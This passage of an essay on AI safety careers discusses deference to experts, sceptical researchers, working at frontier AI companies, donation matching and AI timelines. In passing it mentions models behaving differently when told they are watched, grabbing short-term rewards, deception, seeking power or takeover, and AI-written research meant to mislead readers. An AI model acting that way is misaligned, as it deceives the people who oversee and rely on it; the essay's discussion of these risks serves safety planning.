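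A commenter on *Dangers of deference* similarly says that researchers can trust other people about which questions are worth investigating, but should judge the answers for themselves.

Grantmakers don't fit this division well. They allocate money, so they should defer a lot, but other funders may assume that a project with a grant has been checked. If the grantmaker was only following popular opinion, the grant makes that opinion look better supported than it is. *Dangers of deference* also warns that giving out resources based on other people's opinions creates openings for hype and fraud. A grantmaker who directs tens of millions of dollars therefore needs some independent judgement. Nanda has agreed that people with technical safety skills should take grantmaking more seriously as a career.

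Shah's 2021 advice for alignment researchers separates research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry them out. The table extends that distinction to six roles. Its entries are judgements based on these arguments.

| Role | What to judge personally | What to leave to others | What doubt about the risk costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor giving through a fund | Whether the managers are competent and see the risk in a similar way | Which projects to support | Almost nothing, since the donor can redirect the next gift |
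| Donor choosing projects | How each project would help and whether it needs the money | Technical details, after asking people who know the area | Little, unless the donor puts less effort into choosing |
| Grantmaker | Which plans make sense, whose advice to trust and what nobody is working on | Specialist questions | Some, since potential founders need a convincing reason to start |
| Engineer on a set agenda | Whether the code and the experiment test what they should | The choice of agenda and the case that AI is dangerous | Little, unless motivation suffers |
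| Research lead | How the agenda would make AI safer and when to abandon it | Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is | Little if the lead still thinks the agenda would help, a lot otherwise |
| Strategist | The whole argument, including its weakest steps | Facts from other fields | Little if the strategist can say which step seems wrong, more if the doubt is vague |

An engineer who trusts a research lead about the danger still has to understand the experiment. In the monitoring experiment, for example, an engineer who didn't see why the hint of being watched mattered might change the format of the questions when changing the hint. According to *AGI safety career advice*, people can pick up many of the conceptual foundations on the job, especially in engineering-heavy roles.

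Some engineering needs even less of a view on the risk. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his team increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and had less need for people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Google's Gemini models have to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as running fast and handling several languages, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. An engineer making such changes needs to understand how the system fits together, but doesn't need to know how likely an AI takeover is.

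People who defer to experts still have to choose which ones to trust. Nanda asks whether the expert would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians usually find out when a proof fails, but moral philosophers get much less feedback, so he is more willing to disagree with the philosophers. He would also trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics, but not about how best to teach it.

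### Understanding an argument without believing it

Shah understands the arguments for catastrophe well and isn't persuaded that it will happen by default. He told Wiblin that companies were training models by trial and error on tasks lasting a week at most, so he expects models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than develop the long-term ambitions that would lead them to seek power. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he says the arguments still make catastrophe plausible enough to justify "a significant amount of effort" to prevent it.

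Shah's doubts don't seem to have made him unsuitable for running a safety team. To argue that a week of training is too short, he had to know which step in the argument depends on long-term goals. If companies began training on year-long tasks, he would know that this reason for optimism had become weaker, but someone who had only heard that a Google researcher was optimistic wouldn't.

People can also believe an argument before they understand it. Shlegeris was convinced almost at once by the argument that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. He later noticed that this ignored several reasonable objections, such as that AI might gain power gradually, or that useful safety research might be impossible until people know more about how AGI will work. He thinks these objections have good answers, and he was still convinced ten years later.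 But he warns that people who don't know the whole argument may not recognise an objection that ought to change their minds.

Understanding someone's reasons can even reverse the effect of their opinion. Suppose two people both start with odds of 1 to 6 that a claim is true, or about 14%. They then see separate evidence, and the first ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%, and the second at 1 to 2, or 33%. The second person's evidence tripled their odds, so learning about it should triple the first person's odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, and make them more confident even though the second person is more sceptical. If the first person averaged the two percentages instead, they would drop to 50%.

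The calculation works only if both people are equally good at judging evidence, started from the same odds and saw none of the same evidence. Someone who knows only the friend's 33% can't check any of these conditions, so a strategist who wants to combine experts' views needs to ask for their reasons.

Nanda recommends separating understanding a view from deciding whether it is true. He repeats a researcher's reasoning back in his own words and asks what he has missed. Shah doubts that the two can be completely separated. Nanda gave the example of understanding why people expect AGI soon if larger models keep improving, but not why they think the improvement will continue. Shah replied that this was a part of their view Nanda didn't yet understand, and that any decision based on that view should account for the uncertainty. He thought this disagreement was mostly about words. In practice,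 both would have a strategist acknowledge such gaps in understanding.

### Ben Garfinkel and the value of informed sceptics

Ben Garfinkel sets the direction of the Centre for the Governance of AI as its executive director, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unsafe AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. He said it wasn't unusual for people in his field to say 20%.

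Garfinkel finds some other harms more likely. For example, he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that democracy will suffer if AI can do police work and most people's labour loses its value. Yet he thinks people who care about AI's long-term effects should focus most on unsafe systems, because they have a better chance of changing the outcome there.

He compares automation to the spread of farming, which led to empires, autocratic states and probably more disease. Someone who foresaw all this in 10,000 BC could have done little to stop it, since farming societies could support more people and take land from groups that didn't farm. Automation may be equally hard to resist if countries that adopt it become richer and stronger. A disaster caused by unsafe AI seems less inevitable, because developers might avoid it if enough people test the systems and have time to finish before release.

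A strategist who ranks dangers by probability alone can choose the wrong one to work on, because a less likely danger may be easier to reduce. In an invented example, unsafe AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a research programme could remove a tenth of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points. Another harm of the same size has a 15% chance of happening, but a similar programme could remove only a hundredth of that risk, or 0.15 points.

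Garfinkel has also questioned the arguments for his own field. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he lists the long-term case for prioritising AI among the subjects he has researched. He gives little weight to the classic abstract arguments for AI risk, partly because they seem to prove too much when applied to other cases. One listener to his 80,000 Hours interview lowered their estimated chance of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 10–30% to 5–20%. This is only one person, but it shows how a sceptic can affect people who already take the risk seriously.

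In a forum post, bgarfinkel suggests that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Suppose that someone first hears of several dangers and gives each a 10% chance of leading to existential catastrophe by default. If they could find out for certain which ones would, they would have a 90% chance of becoming less worried about any given one. Researchers have been able to study climate change using models and historical evidence, but for AI they have had to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments. Concern about AI might therefore be high mostly because no one can rule out much.

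Garfinkel adds that it can still be rational to worry more about AI, because a person may expect the danger to prove small and yet be unable to rule out that it is large. For someone planning research, this suggests looking for evidence that could separate the two possibilities instead of collecting more reasons to be afraid.

Garfinkel also thinks self-scepticism is especially important in people who run nonprofits or do other highly autonomous work in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism can't easily tell whether the connections people make at its conferences do any good, whereas a company like Zoom can tell fairly easily whether it is on the right track. Garfinkel cites Elon Musk as a driven founder who got the aim wrong. Musk has said he started SpaceX largely to reduce the chance of human extinction, but even after a nuclear war, Earth would be far more habitable than Mars, so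 building bunkers here would probably protect people better. Grantmakers who look only for energy and ambition could fund similarly misdirected AI safety projects.

Shah and Garfinkel are encouraging examples for doubters, but both had studied the subject for years and thought the risk was worth working on. Two cases also can't show that sceptics do better than believers on average. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks little can be done about it may be an excellent critic, but would have less reason to spend a career trying to reduce it.

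### A field that selects for belief

Garfinkel sees three possible reasons why people who work on AI risk give such high estimates. They may have studied the arguments more carefully than others. Those who were already frightened may have been the most willing to change careers. And people who join any community tend to move towards its average opinion. He thinks all three matter but doesn't know how much each contributes.

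Surveys of AI experts don't easily separate these explanations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Its survey of 111 AI experts found that those least concerned about the risk were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. Learning the concepts may have made people more worried, or those who found the arguments silly at the start may have stopped reading, in which case familiarity is partly a result of concern.

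An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues looked at the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their finding that close networks and shared jargon help the community gain influence but risk making everyone think alike. The ethnographers also noted that people relied heavily on trust and reputation.

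Shlegeris wrote that people's opinions generally improve the longer they spend in effective altruism. Richard Ngo replied that this would fail on any question the whole movement had got wrong, and that nobody inside would notice because they would share the mistake. Shlegeris answered that he had meant opinions improve on average. That may be true, but it matters little if the exception is the question that decides where the money goes. Another commenter recommended looking for good critics outside the movement, even if they are slightly less accurate on average, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as people inside it.

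An organisation that hired only people who expect catastrophe would make this problem worse, and it might turn away good engineers for lacking a belief they don't need. Evidence about what employers look for is mixed. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted engineers who cared about the risk, and Andy Jones wanted people with thoughtful views on AI. Shah said his team needed software engineering, conceptual ability and research taste, but he didn't list a high estimate of the risk. However, Wiblin had asked him which skills were hardest to find, so he may have left out belief in the risk because plenty of applicants already have it.

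The survey of 111 experts measured what they knew and feared, not how well they did their jobs, so it can't show whether belief in the risk improves someone's work. An employer could learn more from a trial task, such as asking a strategist to find the weakest step in an argument or an engineer to find the flaw in an experiment. Applicants who doubt the risk don't have to exaggerate their worry when an interviewer asks why the work matters. They can say, as Shah does, that the danger probably won't happen but is plausible enough to be worth a lot of effort.

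## Whether engineers should work at frontier AI companies

In one week at a frontier AI company, an engineer might earn enough to pay a safety researcher for that week, write a tool that catches a model misbehaving, and help the company train its next model faster. The money and the tool could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but faster training could increase it. An engineer choosing between a nonprofit job and a donation mostly has to ask which does more good, but one considering a frontier company also has to ask whether taking the job would do more good than harm.

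In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks such a job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some roles might be extremely harmful.

### Safety jobs and other jobs

80,000 Hours favours a few kinds of job at these companies: technical safety research and engineering, information security, some governance work, and designing procedures for releasing models safely. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce the risk even if their employer increases it overall. For example, protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whoever owns it.

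Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and build more powerful systems sooner. They include research on larger models, sales, fundraising and recruitment. 80,000 Hours advises against taking them unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Engineers who scale up models probably speed up progress the most. Those who fine-tune models or build applications do less to speed it up, although successful products attract money for the next model.

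An engineer can't always tell from a job title whether the work will mainly make AI safer or more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has helped developers control their models, but it has also made the models more useful and so has arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. Before accepting, an engineer should ask what their first project would be and who could move them to a different team.

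### What people can do from inside

Safety researchers at frontier companies can often use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and can talk to the people who decide how to train and release models. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that he used to assume someone was already making any change that would make the company money, and that nobody would allow any other change. He now thinks this was badly wrong. Hardly anyone in a large company has the job of looking for missed opportunities, and many machine-learning researchers prefer to fix problems they can already see. A safety team can therefore find useful changes that nobody opposes but that nobody else would make for a long time.

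Nanda thinks that joining a company just because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. Among the people who improve safety at DeepMind, only a few senior ones spend their time persuading executives. The engineers support them by showing that a technique works, reducing its cost or writing the code. Decision-makers find it much easier to accept a change that someone has already built.

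Wiblin objected that if safety work makes a product better, the company will pay for it anyway. Nanda replied that the company would probably wait until there was an urgent problem, then use the standard fix of training the model on more examples of the right behaviour. He doesn't expect that fix to work for deception, and wants other methods to be ready. By this argument, an engineer can add a lot by doing the work early, even if the company would eventually have paid someone else to do it.

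Employees can also influence the whole industry. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out how the company would manage the risks of more capable models, led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. But according to a critique summarised in the comments on *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, Anthropic later quietly weakened its policy, for example by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses.

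In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow down automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Outsiders would probably have found it harder to get this endorsement, but it doesn't require either company to slow down.

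The experience is also valuable, since there are few places where engineers can learn more about AI. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone who still owns shares in a company they oversee.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading company can do. But he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on whether the company is good overall, since someone can do good work at a harmful organisation.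 This is a good argument for a safety engineer, but a weak one for an engineer who makes the company's models more powerful.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

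Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Some colleagues who stayed agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but still planned to keep developing more powerful AI. *Anthropic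 researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Amodei also said on television that Coxon's main concern wasn't Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

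Coxon's resignation is most relevant to people who make models more capable, since that was his job, while Joe Benton's is more relevant to safety engineers. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left to join the independent evaluator METR, because the public can't see what happens inside the companies and is unlikely to demand restraint until it can.

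### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further in an open letter on 8 October (Bengio, 2026). He told people at frontier companies who truly prioritise safety that "it is time for you to leave". He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be less responsible, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

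Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. So some engineers who leave could do similar work elsewhere, but the letter doesn't show that everyone could find such a job.

The letter also addresses many people at once, while each reader can decide only about their own career. If hundreds of safety staff left together, they might embarrass a company into slowing down, or it might carry on with fewer people looking for problems. One engineer leaving quietly would probably have neither effect. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining partly because one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. By the same reasoning, losing one wouldn't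 worsen them much, so the argument is mainly a reason to compare the job with what the engineer could do elsewhere. The post also warns that an employee who makes an important discovery might have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

A public resignation can have a much larger effect. Coxon's posts, for example, reached more than 100 million people overnight. But paddo puts that audience at 28 times that of an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI, so nobody should take a job expecting to have the same effect by leaving it.

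### Pressure on judgement

Bengio says he spent years minimising colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility of his life's work doing harm. Employees of frontier companies have the same reason to dismiss warnings, and further reasons in their high pay, shares that reward them for staying, and colleagues who mostly believe in the company. Nanda admits he finds it hard to keep views very different from those of the people around him. He thinks companies with little interest in safety suit only people who are better at this than he is, know how to get things done in an organisation, and can work calmly with colleagues they disagree with.

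Employers can also limit what people say. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic, and needs approval only for public writing about his work there. He also published his disagreements with the company so that people wouldn't take his joining as an endorsement of everything it does. A less well-known engineer might not get such terms, but can still ask for them before signing. Engineers can also live on much less than they earn, so that they can afford to leave.

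### When the employer matches donations

Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate, which makes earning to give there unusually attractive. According to Canelakes, longer-serving staff get a three-to-one match, newer staff get one-to-one, and about half of all staff take part. Someone who joins now may not get more than one-to-one.

Suppose an engineer could donate $75,000 a year from an ordinary technology job, or $100,000 a year in Anthropic shares. The match would bring the share donation to $200,000 at the lower rate or $400,000 at the higher one. If a good engineer is worth $500,000 a year to a safety nonprofit, as in the earlier example, working at the nonprofit does more good than donating $200,000 only if the next-best candidate would do the job less than 60% as well. For a $400,000 donation, the threshold is 20%. This comparison leaves out any harm done by the engineer's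 work at Anthropic.

The engineer adds less than these totals suggest, because the person Anthropic would otherwise hire might also donate. If there is a 50% chance that this person would give the same amount to equally good causes, the engineer adds only half that amount on average. The match also adds less than its full value, because Anthropic's other shareholders bear its cost, as Weinberg notes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, and the founders among them have already pledged to give most of their shares away.

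Promising shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The employee still wants the price to rise, and the match makes each increase worth two or four times as much to the charity. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wanted Carlsmith to take no shares. Someone replied that colleagues may find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but agreed that having no such interest is better when speaking to the public.

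### Setting donations against harm

A donation doesn't cancel out harm just because it is large. If the engineer gives $200,000 to a malaria charity, the people who benefit are only a few of those whom the job may endanger, and none of them agreed to the trade. A donation to AI safety makes up for the added danger only if it removes at least as much risk as the job creates. To find out whether it does, the engineer would have to estimate:

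- how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive because the company hired them instead of the next candidate
- how much an earlier arrival would raise the chance of a catastrophe
- how much each donated dollar would lower it
- how much they could donate from a less harmful job

Nobody knows these numbers, but an example shows how to combine them. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a major machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more worker would increase the field by only 1/6,000. Suppose the engineer speeds up AI progress by that fraction for a year. Suppose that losing a year of preparation would raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that $1 billion in safety donations would lower it by one. A year of the engineer's work would then add about 3.3 in a million to the risk, and each $100,000 donated would remove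 1 in a million.

| Job and yearly donation to AI safety | Risk added by the work, per million | Risk removed by the donation, per million | Net change, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology job, $75,000 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Anthropic, $200,000 with a one-to-one match | 3.3 | 2 | +1.3 |
| Anthropic, $400,000 with a three-to-one match | 3.3 | 4 | −0.7 |

In this example, the engineer with the one-to-one match makes a catastrophe more likely despite giving away $200,000 a year. The one with the three-to-one match reduces the risk, but no more than they would have by staying in the ordinary job. If a lost year of preparation raised the risk by only half a point, both Anthropic jobs would be better than the ordinary one. If the engineer sped up progress by twice as much, both jobs would increase the risk. A well-informed person could believe any of these figures, so the calculation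 can't justify taking a capabilities job in order to donate.

A safety engineer would also count the risk that their work removes. They probably speed up AI progress less than other engineers, so the job might be worth taking even if they donated nothing.

80,000 Hours finds unconvincing the argument that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would take it. The company presumably offered the job to the person it expected to do it best, and a better worker does more harm if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case for refusing work one believes is harmful overall, even if the work would happen anyway.

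### If the risk seems small

A lower estimate of the risk reduces both the estimated harm of speeding up AI and the estimated benefit of safety work. Every number in the table shrinks by the same factor, so AI safety donations offset the same share of the harm, and the one-to-one donor still does more harm than good.

The level of risk does matter if the engineer gives to another cause. In the table, a year of capabilities work does as much harm as taking about $333,000 away from AI safety. In the earlier example, a dollar given to AI safety did 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the other cause if the risk was 20%, and half as much if it was 1%. At 20%, the work would therefore cancel out about $3.3 million in donations to the other cause. At 1%, it would cancel out about $167,000, so giving $200,000 would leave a gain worth about $33,000, less than the $75,000 from the ordinary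 job. At 0.1%, it would cancel out about $17,000, and the Anthropic job would look much better than the ordinary one.

Someone who is undecided can't use the 0.1% figure, because being undecided usually implies a much higher estimate of the risk. People who reach a very low estimate after careful study can use the figure, but they should check that they held that estimate before they saw the salary. They would also see less value in a job preventing AI takeover, and might prefer security work, since stolen models can do damage even if AI never tries to seize power.

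## How faster AI progress affects the choice

A plan to earn and donate for 25 years works only if employers still want human workers for that long. In response to the argument that anyone who isn't a genius or a saint should earn to give, Lydia Nottingham said she thinks typical technology workers have about two to six years before employers replace them with cheaper AI. Nottingham estimated that such a worker would donate less than $100,000 to $300,000 in total.

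Nottingham would rather people prepared for fast AI progress by learning to lead others, coordinate groups with different interests and work with the most advanced AI systems. A technology job that teaches these things might still be worth taking. Nottingham also suggests creating useful jobs instead of taking existing ones, for example by starting an organisation with venture capital. Nottingham (2025) repeated this suggestion that December in *Lydia Nottingham's Quick takes*.

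### Four years of donations or twenty-five

Someone who gives $40,000 a year for 25 years donates $1 million. If their salary stops after four years, they donate $160,000. That would still pay a machine learning PhD a $120,000-a-year stipend for 16 months, so a short career doesn't by itself make earning to give pointless.

The safety job they might have taken instead could also disappear after four years, since an AI system that can replace a programmer at a bank can probably replace one at a nonprofit. A fair comparison therefore shortens both careers. In the earlier example, an engineer added $100,000 a year by taking a safety job that the next-best candidate would have done 80% as well. The table uses that figure and assumes the engineer produces and donates nothing while preparing for the job.

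| Choice | Total value if four years remain | Total value if 25 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety job, no preparation | $400,000 | $2.5 million |
| Safety job after one year of preparation | $300,000 | $2.4 million |
| Safety job after three years of preparation | $100,000 | $2.2 million |
| Donating $40,000 a year from now on | $160,000 | $1 million |

Faster AI progress weakens the case for a safety job most for people who would need long training. An engineer who could start one this year should prefer it whether progress is fast or slow, but one who would need three years to prepare does better by donating if only four years remain.

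Nottingham also argues that the new money from Anthropic's staff will make small donations less valuable. If each dollar did half as much good after the first year, the four years of donations would be worth $100,000 instead of $160,000, the same as the job that takes three years of preparation. This is a stronger reason to doubt earning to give than the prospect of a short career, because it reduces the value of donations but not of the work.

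One reader of Nottingham's post wasn't convinced that AI would change everything soon, and pointed out that the technology worker could fund other people's careers in AI safety. Another thought a person could follow both paths, since many people who earn to give later take direct jobs.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two forecasters who disagree about how soon AI might surpass every human expert. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that this will happen before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without many more computer chips.

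Some forecasts are more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Toby Ord's forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is slower, with a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

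Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, leaves about 14 years of salary, or $560,000 in donations at $40,000 a year. So a person who expects slow progress can reject Nottingham's two to six years and still not be confident of reaching $1 million.

These forecasts also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's published estimates implied only a 28% chance that AI would match the top human experts by January 2029. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence seemed most of a decade away earlier in the year but now seems likely by 2030.

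One reason for the change is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

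That condition is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People may keep earning salaries after AI can do most of their job. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that automating part of a job often raises pay and employment in it. For example, AI is good at reading medical images, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their number has grown. Todd also described a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold and start to crash only several years after AI can do every task. In the model, wages would never fall if people still had to do even 1%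 of tasks.

It would be a mistake to plan donations around a tenfold raise, and programmers could do badly while average wages rise. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, even Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, rejects the idea that today's models could automate all white-collar work. Nottingham's estimate seems possible for some technology jobs but is too pessimistic to treat as the only scenario.

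### Giving now or investing to give later

In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, a British military officer argues that if wages eventually collapse, people who own shares may be the only ones with much to give. The officer was considering a trading job that would pay about £250,000 a year. The plan was to build up investments before human work lost its value, then use the money to help people left destitute. The officer would still put safety or governance work first for anyone with a clear way into it.

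A reader calculated that someone following this plan might have about £635,000 by the end of 2030 if they started with £50,000, saved £110,000 a year for four years and earned a 10% annual return. That would put them in roughly the wealthiest 8% of people in Britain, but the reader guessed that more than 500 effective altruists would be richer.

Tax relief favours giving now over saving to give later. Another reader worked out that someone who earns £250,000 and lives on £45,000 could give away about £185,000 a year, because British donors get tax relief on their gifts. If they saved instead, they would get no relief and have about £110,000 to invest, which would take between five and six years to grow to £185,000 at 10% a year. By then they might have no salary to claim the relief against. A donor-advised fund avoids this problem, since the donor gets the relief when the money goes in.

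A donor to AI safety also must spend the money before the decisive events happen. Suppose a donor could give $100,000 now or invest it for three years at 10% a year, which would turn it into $133,100. If there is a 30% chance that AI will have made the donation useless by then, its expected value falls to about $93,000. If new donors have meanwhile funded the best opportunities, so that each dollar does half as much good, it falls further to about $47,000. The donor should give now unless they expect much higher returns or much less competition from other donors.

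AI shares might provide those returns. If they tripled in three years, the same calculation would give $105,000, slightly more than giving now. But they are most likely to triple if AI progresses quickly, which is when the donor is most likely to be too late. Anthropic's shareholders would also be richer and could fund more of the same projects. If AI shares crashed instead, much of the expected new funding would disappear, and a donor with money in something else could do an unusual amount of good. So anyone saving for future AI safety grants has a reason to hold assets that would keep their value in a crash.

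Donors can also give before the new money from Anthropic's staff arrives. Nottingham reports that Jeff Kaufman was trying to give sooner because those staff would soon have billions to donate. Most of them can't sell their shares yet, so a group that needs money this winter can't rely on them. Todd cites METR, which said it had about 30 amazing projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. He thinks money can do a lot over the next few years by paying for staff and computing power.

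The calculation is different for people giving to other causes. One reader told the officer that someone who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from a better vaccine in 2035. The officer replied that good investments would probably grow faster than the cost of helping people. That may be right for a donor who is sure to donate later, but another reader had met a surprising number of people who said they were earning to give and didn't seem to give much.

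### Engineering when AI writes most of the code

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, states that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. In an interview the next month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though the trend may have changed since the company measured it.

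Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Engineers whose main skill is writing code to someone else's specification can expect that skill to lose value.

Reviewing code may become more valuable for a while. Todd says engineers feel busier because each now manages perhaps 10 AI agents and can't review their output fast enough. Safety experiments need this kind of review too, and an engineer who notices that two versions of a test differ in format is still useful when AI wrote both.

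Work that takes judgement may also need people for longer. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

Automation gives safety groups another way to spend donations. Patel reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day by the end of August 2026. At that rate, a $40,000 donation would supply one researcher for less than six days. Safety groups could therefore use far more money than their payrolls alone would require, but one ordinary donor can't buy much agent use. A group could make the money last longer with cheaper models and an engineer who knows which runs are worth paying for.

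### Mathematics and strategy

AI has advanced fastest where people can check the answer. Patel recounts that in 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In autumn 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord argued that there was very little evidence that AI could "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without doing either. He thinks this matters even more for AI research, because a company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient and can find out by running the experiment.

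This argument is convincing for experimental work, including much of safety engineering, but it doesn't carry over well to strategy, because no test run will show whether governments should sign a particular treaty. Mathematics has a similar problem, even though mathematicians can check a proof line by line. In Patel's June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, they discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

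Joe Carlsmith applied this distinction to safety in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. People can judge some of that research by whether a score improves and some by ordinary experiments, but they have to judge conceptual work mostly by thinking and arguing about it. If an AI system wrote 1,000 strategy papers in an afternoon, somebody would still have to work out which were right. Persuasive papers with one bad assumption would be the hardest to reject, whether the assumption was an honest mistake or was meant to mislead readers.

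Conceptual researchers could therefore stay useful for longer than engineers, but the lack of feedback makes this hard to predict. Human strategists' work is also hard to verify, so decision-makers may start trusting AI advice simply because it is quick and sounds sensible. Researchers have little protection from automation if they mainly summarise what others have written, and more if they can choose the question, find the weak step in an argument and explain it to a minister.

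The research also has to be finished in time. A paper that helps a company decide next spring how far to trust AI-written safety research could be useful even if AI takes over strategy research in 2029. A ten-year programme to settle what people should want from the future might be more valuable if completed, but it might well take too long.

### Planning for several timelines

Todd describes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, perhaps leading to AGI between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving much and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

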